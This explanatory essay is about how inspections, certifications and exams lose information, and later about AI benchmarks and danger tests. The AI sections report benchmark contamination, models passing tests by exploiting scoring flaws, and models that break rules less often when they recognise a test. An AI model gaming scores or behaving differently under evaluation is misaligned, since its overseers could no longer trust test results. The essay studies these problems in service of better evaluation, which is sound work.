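A surgical team that skips its checklist has more to fear from a colleague who might walk in and watch than from its own records. Random inspection creates a similar risk of being watched, because the regulator picks whom to visit by lot. No owner can count on avoiding a visit, and inspectors can't skip a factory because its record is clean.

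### Random visits to workplaces

California's workplace safety agency chooses some of its inspections at random, which created a natural experiment. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency had picked with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but didn't. Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The study detected no harm to employment, wages, sales or the firms' survival.

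Choosing workplaces by lottery matters because inspectors often go where something has just gone wrong. A workshop that averages five injuries a year may have ten in an unlucky year, be inspected, and then return to five even if the inspection had no effect. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), from a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that studies without random selection can be highly inaccurate even if they compare inspected workplaces with similar uninspected ones.

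Firms might also have reported fewer injuries without actually having fewer. If they had simply stopped reporting cuts and sprains, the injuries left in the records would have been the expensive ones, and the average cost of an injury would have risen. Instead, it fell by about 19% (0.74/0.91 ≈ 0.81), because total costs fell by 26% and injuries by 9%. The 26% is probably less certain than the 9%, though, because a few terrible accidents can dominate the costs.

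Brad Hammock, a lawyer for employers, said in *The evidence is in* that it would have been a bigger story if enforcement had no effect. Both groups in the study had faced the same chance of a visit, so the 9% measures only the effect of an actual visit. Any effect of the threat of inspection would be additional.

Random visits find fewer faults per visit than visits guided by complaints. Suppose 100 of 1,000 workplaces are dangerous and the agency can visit 100. Random visits will find about 10 of the dangerous ones, while visits guided by complaints might find 40. But only the random visits let the agency estimate that roughly a tenth of all workplaces are dangerous. An agency that wants both to find dangerous workplaces and to know how common they are could split its visits, though its estimate would be less precise.

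### Planted weapons

Airport screeners can stop noticing knives because they so rarely see one, and picking bags at random doesn't solve this. To counter it, airports use software called threat image projection, which inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag is safe, and the machine records whether they caught the inserted item and tells them. The US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing the system in 2000, and officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

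Planting test items makes weapons less rare for screeners and gives them feedback that real bags seldom provide. It also lets an airport measure how often they detect the items. A screener who finds 160 of 200 planted items has a detection rate of 80%, give or take about 6 points. An airport can't calculate this rate from real weapons, because they are too rare and nobody knows how many got through.

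Researchers have used these records to find when attention slips. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study of checkpoint screeners in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The first drop was only 2%, but detection then fell faster. An airport can respond by rotating its staff sooner.

It is harder to show that planted images help screeners catch real weapons. The newly trained airport officers in the experiment stayed better at finding weapons after screening a set of bags in which weapons were common, which is encouraging but indirect evidence. The images also have to look real. *Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues* (2018) stresses that screeners should not be able to find the planted items just by spotting flaws in the projection. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger,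 in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, used images from an international airport and note that some of them look artificial. If a screener catches 70% of realistic threats, and 30% of the planted images have flaws that always reveal them, the recorded detection rate will be 79%, and part of the airport's check on its screeners will have become a formality.

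### A petrol-driven alarm clock

Planted failures can test a whole certification programme. In 2009 and 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, used them to test Energy Star, the government's energy-saving label. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and applied for certification of 20 products that didn't exist. The energy figures in the applications met the programme's requirements, so an examiner could catch the fakes only by checking whether the figures were true.

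Energy Star certified 15 of the 20 fake products, rejected two and had not responded about the other three by the end of the investigation. One certified product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials conceded that probably nobody had read the description, because the software alerted them only to unusual figures. Another was an air cleaner whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Officials queried a dehumidifier claimed to be 20% more efficient than any rival, but approved it after the fake company confirmed the figure by email. Real firms then tried to buy from two of the fake companies.

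The programme required outside verification for only four of the 20 products. In two cases, officials checked with the outside body and rejected the product. For the third, an air cleaner, they asked the applicant whether it met the safety standard and accepted the answer. The fourth application was among those that got no reply. Two rejections are a small sample, but they suggest a check works better if the examiner contacts the laboratory directly.

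Energy Star approved 88% of the fake applications it decided on. Even if it approved every genuine product, a genuine product was at most 1.13 times as likely to pass as a fake (the likelihood ratio). That figure applies to applicants willing to invent everything, and most manufacturers would risk their reputations by doing so. Officials said they also relied on tests of products on sale and on complaints from competitors, such as those that had led to action over some LG refrigerators. GAO didn't test these later checks, though government inspectors had earlier found them weak.

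The programme had already published a plan in December 2009 for independent laboratories to test most kinds of product before certification, so GAO was not solely responsible for the reforms. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* nevertheless describes the overhaul as following an embarrassing report. Outside testing is also weaker if manufacturers choose and pay the laboratory. Gujarat's remedy of random assignment and payment from a central fund would apply there too.

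### New questions on an old scale

Exam questions leak, so many examiners keep an item bank, a large stock of questions whose difficulty they have already measured, and draw each paper from a different part of it. They often measure a new question's difficulty by including it in a real exam without counting the answers towards the score.

The question bank has to be big. Suppose it has 2,000 questions, and 200 former candidates each post ten that they remember, spread randomly over the bank. Allowing for repeats, the posts would cover about 63% of the bank (1 − *e*⁻¹). With 20,000 questions they would cover about 10%, but somebody would have to write and try out ten times as many questions.

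New questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones, in which case the same score no longer means the same thing. Equating corrects for this. In a common method, the examiner repeats some of last year's questions and uses them to judge whether this year's candidates are stronger. The simplest version, which assumes that a difference in ability moves both sets of scores equally, is:

new pass mark = old pass mark + change in average on the other questions − change in average on the repeated questions

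| | Last year | This year | This year, if the repeated questions leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on repeated questions | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Average on other questions | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| Pass mark on other questions | 50% | 45% | 40% |

In the middle column, candidates did as well as last year on the repeated questions and worse on the others, so the new questions must be harder and the pass mark should fall by 5 points. In the last column, the candidates are no better than last year's and the new questions are no harder, but the leak makes the candidates look stronger. The examiner wrongly concludes that the new questions are 10 points harder and lowers the pass mark, so weak candidates can pass even if they never saw a leaked question.

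Even a huge, perfectly secret question bank is little use if its questions follow a pattern. If every question about a triangle's area gives the base and the height, a pupil can learn to multiply them and halve the result. The pupil will then answer a thousand versions correctly but not know what to do when a question gives the three sides instead. The American pupils whom Koretz and colleagues retested did as well on a new form of their usual test as on the original, but worse on a competitor's test. To detect this kind of coaching, an examiner has to change the type of question as well as the numbers.

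Changing a test to surprise coaches conflicts with equating, which works only if the old and new papers measure the same thing in much the same way. The more an examiner changes the test, the less anyone can say about whether standards have risen or fallen. A reasonable compromise is to keep most of the paper stable, use unfamiliar types of question in the rest, and report the results of those questions separately.

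### Retiring a test for doctors

Some tests cost more to run than they seem to be worth. Step 2 Clinical Skills (Step 2 CS) was part of the examination for an American medical licence from 2004. According to *Making the grade*, each candidate took histories from 12 "standardized patients" (people trained to act as patients), examined them and wrote up notes. To pass, a candidate had to succeed in clinical work, communication and spoken English at the same sitting.

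In an earlier practical test, introduced in 1916, the National Board of Medical Examiners had candidates examine real patients, according to *The Past, Present, and Future of the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (Tsichlis, Del Re and Carmody, 2021). By the late 1950s, studies had found that the result depended more on the examiner than on the candidate, and the board dropped the test in 1964. The later use of trained actors and checklists was meant to solve this problem.

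Critics of Step 2 CS complained about its price and its high pass rate. Registration cost $1,300, and most students also had to travel to one of a handful of test centres. The Association of American Medical Colleges' article *What the elimination of a major medical licensing exam — Step 2 CS* reports that 95% of candidates from American and Canadian medical schools passed on their first attempt in 2019. Candidates therefore paid $26,000 in registration fees for each first-attempt failure. Doximity's opinion piece *The pandemic is revealing what med students always suspected* adds that 87% of those who retook the test passed, which puts the cost of each repeat failure at nearly $200,000.

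Lehman and Guercio (2013), in *The Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam*, called the test a poor return on investment and estimated that it cost over $1.1 million for each student who failed more than once. Such figures are very sensitive to the failure rate. If 2% of candidates failed at first and 9% of those failed again, the fees would come to about $720,000 per repeat failure, excluding travel.

However, cost per failure is a poor way to judge a test because it leaves out the value of what candidates learn to pass it. If medical schools taught clinical skills so well that nobody failed, the cost per failure would be infinite. Defenders of Step 2 CS made this argument. Toshi Uchida of Northwestern University told AAMC that schools had given clinical skills more attention because of the test, and he worried that some would now cut back on expensive teaching.

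There is some evidence for such effects, mostly from an earlier version of the test, which foreign graduates had to take from 1998. About 97% of them passed, but the number of foreign graduates taking the first written examination fell by nearly two-thirds from the two years before the test was introduced to the two years after. Tsichlis and colleagues attribute the decline to self-selection. Some of those who stayed away were probably weak candidates, though others may have been unable to afford the trip. Hospital training directors thought the share of new arrivals who lacked basic skills had fallen slightly, by 1 to 4 percentage points depending on the skill.

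Preparation could also mean coaching. One American medical school spent $26,000 on a practice test that copied the format of Step 2 CS, with six cases and 20 actors. Its failure rate fell from 4.5% to 2.1%, while the national rate rose from 3.8% to 5.1%. In a class of about 180, that is a fall from about eight failures to four, which could be chance. If it wasn't chance, the figures still don't establish whether the additional students who passed had become better at examining patients or only at taking this test.

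Two studies by the board found modest correlations between parts of the Step 2 CS score and later ratings of the same skills in hospital, but none for gathering data from patients. Critics concluded that Step 2 CS had mainly tested English, because the English test for doctors that later replaced it for foreign graduates had a similar pass rate. That is weak evidence by itself, since two tests can have the same pass rate but fail different people. Stronger evidence is that 80% of the failures in the earlier version of Step 2 CS were due to poor English or interpersonal skills.

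*Do clinical and communication skills scores on credentialing exams predict potentially inappropriate antibiotic prescribing?* looked much further ahead, at foreign medical graduates 8 to 15 years into practice. Doctors with higher interpersonal scores were less likely to prescribe antibiotics for colds and sinusitis, while clinical scores made no significant difference. All of these doctors had passed, so their interpersonal scores contained information that the pass/fail result left out.

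None of this research ended the test, and neither did a 2016 student petition with over 16,000 signatures. In March 2020 the pandemic made it impossible to put candidates and actors in the same room, and the sponsors promised a version that was "appreciably better" within 12 to 18 months. They considered an online test, but it would have had no physical examination and would hardly have been cheaper. On 26 January 2021 the licensing programme announced that it had no plans to bring Step 2 CS back (USMLE, 2021). The interruption probably made the decision easier, because the sponsors only had to decline to rebuild the test rather than abolish a working one and take the blame for whatever came next.

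The effect on doctors is hard to isolate. *Conducting an objective structured clinical examination under COVID-restricted conditions* notes that the pandemic halted the equivalent tests for osteopathic doctors in the United States and for doctors in Canada, so the most natural comparison groups also lost their tests. The pandemic disrupted teaching as well. *Effect of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Medical Student Performance and Evaluation Scores* reports that students at one school who had missed time with patients did better than earlier classes on the written Step 2 test, but worse on the physical examination part of the school's own practical test. They may have lacked practice, or they may have stopped preparing for Step 2 CS. Either way, their written scores did not reveal the decline in their practical skills. This matters because USMLE said its remaining tests would continue to assess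 some elements of clinical reasoning and communication.

Schools now have to judge these skills themselves, and Rachel Yudkowsky of the University of Illinois warned in the AAMC article about their "failure to fail their own students". Medical schools in Florida have set up a joint scheme, which *The Florida Clinical Skills Collaborative* describes. It would do most to prevent leniency if the schools examined one another's students. *Can We Increase the Value and Decrease the Cost of Clinical Skills* (2018) had argued for keeping the national test but making it cheaper and giving candidates more feedback. This was reasonable because the test probably improved teaching, but after 15 years its sponsors had only modest evidence that it identified bad doctors.

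### Secrecy and the pass mark

Candidates for Step 2 CS learned little more than whether they had passed in each of three broad areas, because the examiners kept the data behind the scores secret. Secrecy has a purpose, since candidates who knew the actors' checklists could recite the right questions to every patient without understanding the answers. But a candidate who fails without an explanation doesn't know what to improve and can't spot a marking error. Banks raised the same objection to the Federal Reserve's secret models. Tsichlis and colleagues suggest sending each candidate detailed comments privately. They also suggest waiving the fee for a second attempt, since an examiner that charges for retakes earns money from failures.

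Strict tests also fail some competent people who have a bad day. Suppose 800 of 1,000 candidates are competent and would score 70 on average, the other 200 would average 50, and luck spreads each group's scores around its average with a standard deviation of 10.

| Pass mark | Competent candidates who fail | Other candidates who pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18 | 100 | 2.0 |
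| 55 | 53 | 62 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 127 | 32 | 5.3 |

Raising the pass mark from 55 to 60 keeps out 30 more incompetent candidates but fails 74 more competent ones. That is worthwhile only if licensing an incompetent person does at least about two and a half times as much harm as turning away a competent one, which is probably true of surgeons but may not be true of hairdressers.

Retakes give competent candidates who failed through bad luck another chance, but they also help less competent candidates pass. With a pass mark of 60 and up to three attempts, nearly all the competent candidates would eventually pass, but so would about 40% of the others, which lowers the likelihood ratio from 5.3 to 2.5. According to Tsichlis and colleagues, most students who failed Step 2 CS passed the next time without further preparation, so many of the first failures may have been bad luck.

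A longer test reduces both kinds of error. Four times as many questions, or actors playing patients, would halve the effect of luck. With a pass mark of 60, only 18 competent candidates would then fail and 5 incompetent ones would pass. For Step 2 CS, quadrupling the number of actors would have meant 48 of them over four days and, if costs rose in proportion, a fee of $5,200.

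## How tests of AI capability and danger lose information

Developers publish test scores with each new AI model, and customers and governments use them to compare models, so the scores work as certificates. Lengthening these tests costs much less than lengthening an exam for medical students, because a computer can set hundreds of programming tasks and mark the answers without an examiner. But leaked or badly written questions do as much damage here as in schools, and they can ruin a test within months.

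### What happens in a benchmark run

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains how Epoch, a research institute, runs a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. The model receives a project's code, a description of a fault and some tools, and it may read and write only a limited amount of text. A program called the scaffold carries out the model's commands and returns the results until the model finishes or reaches the limit. Epoch then runs unit tests, short programs that check whether the code behaves correctly. The score is the share of tasks in which every unit test passes.

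The examiner's choices affect the score. When Epoch upgraded its scaffold, computing environment and text limits in February 2026, the models it retested scored significantly higher. Epoch also blocks internet access and deletes the later history of each project, which contains the human programmers' solution.

Examiners don't always use the same tasks, either. Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers, and OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477. A model that solves 357 of 477 tasks scores 74.8%, but it would score only 71.4% on all 500 if it failed the 23 missing ones. Epoch expects its omissions to matter far less, since models had already solved 11 of the 16 elsewhere.

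Even with identical rules, a score of 75% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of about 4 points. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, shows several leading models between 70% and 76.8% on this benchmark in February 2026. Their order is therefore weak evidence of which is best at programming.

### SWE-bench from 2% to retirement

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original *SWE-bench* because models were doing too well on short programming exercises. They collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, from 12 popular projects. They kept only those that resolved a reported issue and included at least one test that failed before the human fix and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks, of which the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96%, or about 45.

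The projects were public, so models might have seen the solutions in training, which is known as contamination. To check for this, Jimenez and colleagues compared models' results on tasks from before 2023 with their results on later ones, using an easier version of the test that showed the models which files to change. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, and most other models also showed little difference. This suggests that contamination did little to raise the scores of the 2023 models, but later models could learn from everything people published about the tasks afterwards.

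Many tasks also turned out to be unfair. OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified. According to Stanford HAI, the best performance on this version rose from about 60% of a human baseline in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. The headline in the web summary of Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) doesn't mention the baseline. The highest raw score in the report's chart is 76.8%, from February 2026. A comment on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a score of 93.9% in April 2026.

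By then OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function with a particular name, which the task description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify. One task described a single problem, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

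Such faults matter more as models improve. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If a model scores 20%, they can account for at most about a fifth of its failures. If it scores 80.9%, the best score when OpenAI published the audit, they could account for up to 86%. A developer who tried to eliminate those remaining failures would mostly be training the model to guess what the tests require.

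A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, failing only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. The engineers judged some of these extremely difficult but not strictly impossible, so the model may have inferred the missing details from the surrounding code. It may also have already seen the answers. *Section 6*, a third party's summary of part of the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests), says that the gains remained when Anthropic filtered out solutions that looked memorised. This check is useful, but Anthropic ran it on its own model.

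OpenAI found clear signs of contamination in earlier models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it mentioned an option that the task did not specify and that the project had added in a later version. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task over 15 turns. A GPT-5.2 model and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced the human-written fix for certain tasks from short hints, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID alone.

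This proves that the models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points they gained from it. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to drop the benchmark. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reports in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history. But OpenAI was criticising a test it had created, and it reported contamination in its own model. Epoch AI, which has no model to sell, now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though its earlier review estimated the error rate at 5–10% and called it relatively low.

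OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a similar audit, in which AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) and human engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked too little and accepted incomplete solutions.

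Contamination was rarer and milder in SWE-bench Pro, so newer material helped with that problem, but it did not help with the marking. Both benchmarks took their tests from pull requests, and programmers write those tests to check one particular change rather than to recognise every correct solution.

### What a passing solution is worth

METR measured how often the automatic tests accept poor work. It asked four maintainers of three of the SWE-bench projects to review solutions as they would any contribution. Five models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025, had each attempted 95 tasks, and 265 of their 475 solutions had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed human solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each solution. They approved 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided the models' approval rates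 by 0.68 to allow for differences of opinion among maintainers.

Even after this adjustment, about half of the solutions that passed the tests were not good enough to use. METR's averages imply roughly these numbers:

| | Acceptable to a maintainer | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the automatic tests | 150 | 115 |
| Failed the automatic tests | 0 (assumed) | 210 |

Of the 325 unacceptable solutions, 115 passed, so an acceptable solution was at most 2.8 times as likely to pass as an unacceptable one. The test was far from a formality, but a customer who took a score of 60% to mean "fixes 60% of our faults" would have expected about twice as many fixes as met the maintainers' standard.

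The zero in the table is METR's assumption. When maintainers looked at a small sample of failed solutions, they found a good one in only one of 27 tasks. The 82 faulty tasks in OpenAI's audit don't necessarily contradict this, because the two groups checked different things. OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that a strong model kept failing and looked for any correct solution that the tests might reject, whereas METR looked at particular solutions from three projects.

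Some rejected solutions did not fix the fault or broke other code, but others were only badly written, and a company in a hurry might accept those. METR also points out that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections, and newer models may do better anyway.

Comparing gains on two tests, as researchers did in Texas, gives a rough measure of score inflation. Scores on the automatic tests rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' adjusted approval rate. METR treats this as weak evidence because the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level, and in one of the three projects the approval rate rose faster.

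### When a high score reflects ability

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the benchmark saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

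Most of the rise from 5% to 97.6% must reflect greater mathematical ability, because corrections to a few dozen problems can't explain so large a change, and a model can't simply copy a solution that nobody has published. But the two scores aren't strictly comparable. The first was on 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43, which Epoch published after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and can see many of its problems, so the most convincing results are on the problems that Epoch withholds from OpenAI.

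SWE-bench Verified stopped separating the best models because it was badly marked and its answers had leaked, and FrontierMath Tier 4 did so because it was saturated. Someone choosing between two leading models learns little from either test. FrontierMath still works well for checking whether a cheaper model can do hard mathematics, because weak models still fail it. SWE-bench Verified is less useful for assessing weaker models, since its marking errors and leaked answers affect their scores too.

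### Exams written for people

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers. The researcher Eric Martínez later found that this ranking compared GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it in July. Compared with July candidates, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile. Cannell had suspected that American school tests used a similarly weak comparison group.

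GPT-4 would still have passed, and models have improved greatly since then. The more lasting problem is what a pass means. A bar exam tests a small part of a lawyer's work, but people who can do that part can usually do, or quickly learn, many things the exam leaves out, and examiners rely on this. Someone who can analyse a contract dispute can also read a calendar and remember what a client said in the morning. No exam checks these abilities, because nearly every candidate has them.

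Abilities that go together in people don't always go together in AI models. A person who wins a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad can almost certainly read a clock with hands, but the same can't be assumed of a model. Stanford HAI reports that a Google model performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 Olympiad, while the best model on a clock-reading test was right only about half the time, compared with about 90% for people.

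Models can also depend on familiar wording. In a planning test that Stanford HAI describes, researchers scrambled each problem's description but kept its logical structure. Of 45 block-stacking problems, a conventional planning program solved 28 in either version, while the language model DeepSeek R1 solved only three of the scrambled ones. A person might also find the scrambled version confusing, so the drop doesn't prove that the model had memorised the originals. But it does show that a model's success on the usual version is weak evidence that it can solve the same problem in other words.

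An exam for people can be a fair test of a model if the model's job looks like the exam. A law firm that wants short answers to legal questions can learn something from a model's bar exam score. A firm that wants the model to handle a client's whole case would learn more by testing it on some old cases.

### Private questions and constant renewal

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new programming tasks specifically to test models. It also invests in tasks that experts write and keep private. In its GDPval benchmark, experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. This approach avoids the rigid marking of SWE-bench, but OpenAI acknowledges that it takes a lot of resources.

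Keeping questions private makes it harder for models to learn the answers, but also harder for outsiders to find bad questions. SWE-bench's tests and task descriptions were public, so engineers could show that one test required a function name its description didn't mention. Such a mistake can remain for years in secret tasks, as it can in the Federal Reserve's secret models.

Invalid questions are common enough to worry about. Stanford HAI cites invalid-question rates of 2% to 42% on nine widely used benchmarks. But the axis of its chart is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of invalid questions among the 50 that a detection method ranked as most suspicious. If the label has that meaning here, the rate across a whole benchmark could be much lower than 42%.

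Test questions are also hard to keep private, because an examiner who tests a model on its developer's computers has to send the questions there. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models within a year. This doesn't prove that a developer trained on the samples. An examiner can reduce the risk by signing a contract that forbids the developer to keep the questions, or by running the model on separate computers.

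Another approach is to keep replacing the questions. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues proposed testing models on programming issues that arose after the models were trained. The examiner then has to adjust scores for differences in difficulty between the old and new tasks, or a higher score might mean only that the new tasks were easier. Automatic collection makes frequent replacement affordable, but it would also have kept bringing in the kind of badly matched tests that spoiled SWE-bench Pro. Expert review would catch many of them but cost much more.

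Users of Arena, a public website, continually write new questions, so models can't memorise them in advance. Each user sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. But Stanford HAI cites research showing that training on Arena data improves results on tests derived from Arena. This suggests that models can learn what Arena's users like, as American pupils learned the style of their usual test.

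Developers may also enter several versions of a model and publish the best result. If a company enters ten equally good versions, and chance moves each rating by about 10 points, the best will look about 15 points better than it is. In March 2026 the top four companies' models were within 25 points of each other, and voters prefer a model with a 25-point lead about 54% of the time.

### Danger tests that models no longer fail

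To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer gives it tasks that such a person would need done. If the model fails, the developer can certify that it doesn't pose this danger. Developers call this a "rule-out" test. It works well for weak models, because a model that can't explain a published laboratory method can hardly guide a beginner through it.

Success is harder to interpret. A model that explains the method correctly might still be unable to help when an experiment goes wrong. These invented figures show what happens as models become more knowledgeable:

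| | Weaker models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless models that fail the tasks and are cleared | 90% | 5% |
| Dangerous models that fail the tasks and are cleared | 5% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio of being cleared | 18 | 5 |
| Dangerous models' likelihood of not being cleared, relative to harmless ones | 9.5 times | 1.04 times |

Nearly all the stronger models succeed at the tasks, so success is almost no evidence of danger. Failure would still be some evidence of safety, but these models hardly ever fail. A danger test loses its use when it can rule out danger for hardly any model, unlike the neck verse, which lost its meaning because nearly every prisoner passed.

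A failure also means little if the examiner didn't bring out the model's full ability. Gringras and Salahshoor looked at thousands of academic papers that tested language models and found that the typical paper used models well behind the best available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch's capability index, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. For most papers, they had to estimate when the testing took place. Among the 746 that gave a date and used a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points, so the size of the typical gap is uncertain. Even so, a report that "AI" failed a dangerous task is hard to interpret without knowing which model was tested and whether it had the tools that a criminal would give it.

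In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the model saturates many of its most concrete, objectively scored tests. That left Anthropic with methods it considers less certain, such as looking for acceleration in the trend of past scores and asking its staff about the model's strengths and weaknesses. It describes the trends as "highly noisy and backward-looking" and the staff reports as inherently subjective. It still concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low, but acknowledged that this involved judgement calls.

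For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed its danger threshold. It applied strong safeguards anyway, including classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous exchanges. This makes sense if unnecessary safeguards do little harm compared with a disaster. If an unnecessary safeguard does 1 unit of harm and an unguarded dangerous model would do 100, a developer should apply the safeguard whenever the chance of danger is above 1%, even if no test has established whether the model is dangerous. The developer then has to show that the safeguards work, which requires another test. In February 2026, OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" hacking capability as a precaution.

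Anthropic also has a higher threshold, for new weapons far more destructive than any past catastrophe, and it judged that the model had not crossed it. Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people with doctorates in biology used the model to construct catastrophic scenarios. Every plan they produced had at least one critical flaw, as did every plan a model produced by itself. Experts consistently produced largely workable scenarios. Their success shows that the task was possible, so failing it was evidence of limited ability, unlike failing an impossible SWE-bench task.

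This argument has two weak points. First, the trial used an earlier version of the model, and Anthropic relied on automatic tests to show that the final version had comparable abilities. To the extent that those tests are saturated, they would miss an improvement. Second, Anthropic concedes that, on a very literal reading of its policy, this model and many others already give "significant help" to the people the higher threshold is about. It argues that the policy was meant to cover much greater help, and says it will probably revise the wording. That may well be the sensible reading, but outsiders can't easily check a company that interprets its own threshold after seeing the result.

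### Long tasks and cheating

METR tries to avoid saturation by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimates the model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The scale has no maximum, but METR has too few long tasks and considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current set.

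A comment on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* shows how unstable time-horizon estimates become near the top of a test. Under the commenter's method for converting SWE-bench scores into time horizons, a rise from 80.8% to 93.9% lengthened the horizon from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The commenter had never published the method because nobody knew the highest score an honest model could reach, and without that number the horizons "could really be anything".

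Cheating adds further uncertainty. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves four honestly, fails three, and gets the right result on the other three by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Its success rate is 40% if the examiner counts cheating as failure, 70% if the examiner counts it as success, and 57% if the examiner drops those three tasks. The model's horizon is therefore below 20 hours under the first rule and above 20 hours under the other two.

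In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the model's cheating, and did not regard the figures as robust. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for someone who wants to know how much work the model will do without cheating. Someone worried about danger may prefer to count it as success, because getting around the rules also takes skill.

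### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that some models mentioned in their written reasoning that a situation looked like a test. The models broke the rules less often when they thought they were being tested. A language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect them.

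Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the cases it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will break the rule in 2.8% of them. If its successor breaks the rule at the same two rates but recognises 95% of tests, the figure falls to 1.45%, and the developer will appear to have nearly halved the problem. In ordinary use, both models will break the rule close to 10% of the time, as long as they seldom mistake real work for a test.

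A model's written reasoning gives only a rough measure of this effect, because the model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview also reports that, late in testing, the company discovered oversights that had put it at risk of overestimating how reliably it could monitor the model's reasoning.

More realistic tests would help, for instance ones that use real documents and ordinary working conditions, but they also need to last long enough to reveal failures that develop over many messages. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that a model can look safe when an examiner judges each answer separately, yet fail when someone spreads a harmful request over many innocent-looking messages, and it recommends judging whole conversations. The article is a perspective piece without new measurements,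 but it cites several experiments that found this weakness.

Developers can also monitor models in ordinary use, much as Europe now collects fuel consumption records from cars on the road. Because the monitored tasks are real work, a model has less chance of distinguishing them from unmonitored ones. But monitoring detects a dangerous act only when the model attempts it, so it can't replace testing before release.

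## Certificates and audits for AI companies and products

AI developers choose most of the tests run on their models and decide how much of the results to publish. Several governments now want outsiders to check AI companies and products, but most of the new schemes have not examined any yet. New York City has the longest record. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers choose among job applicants.

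### Bias audits in New York

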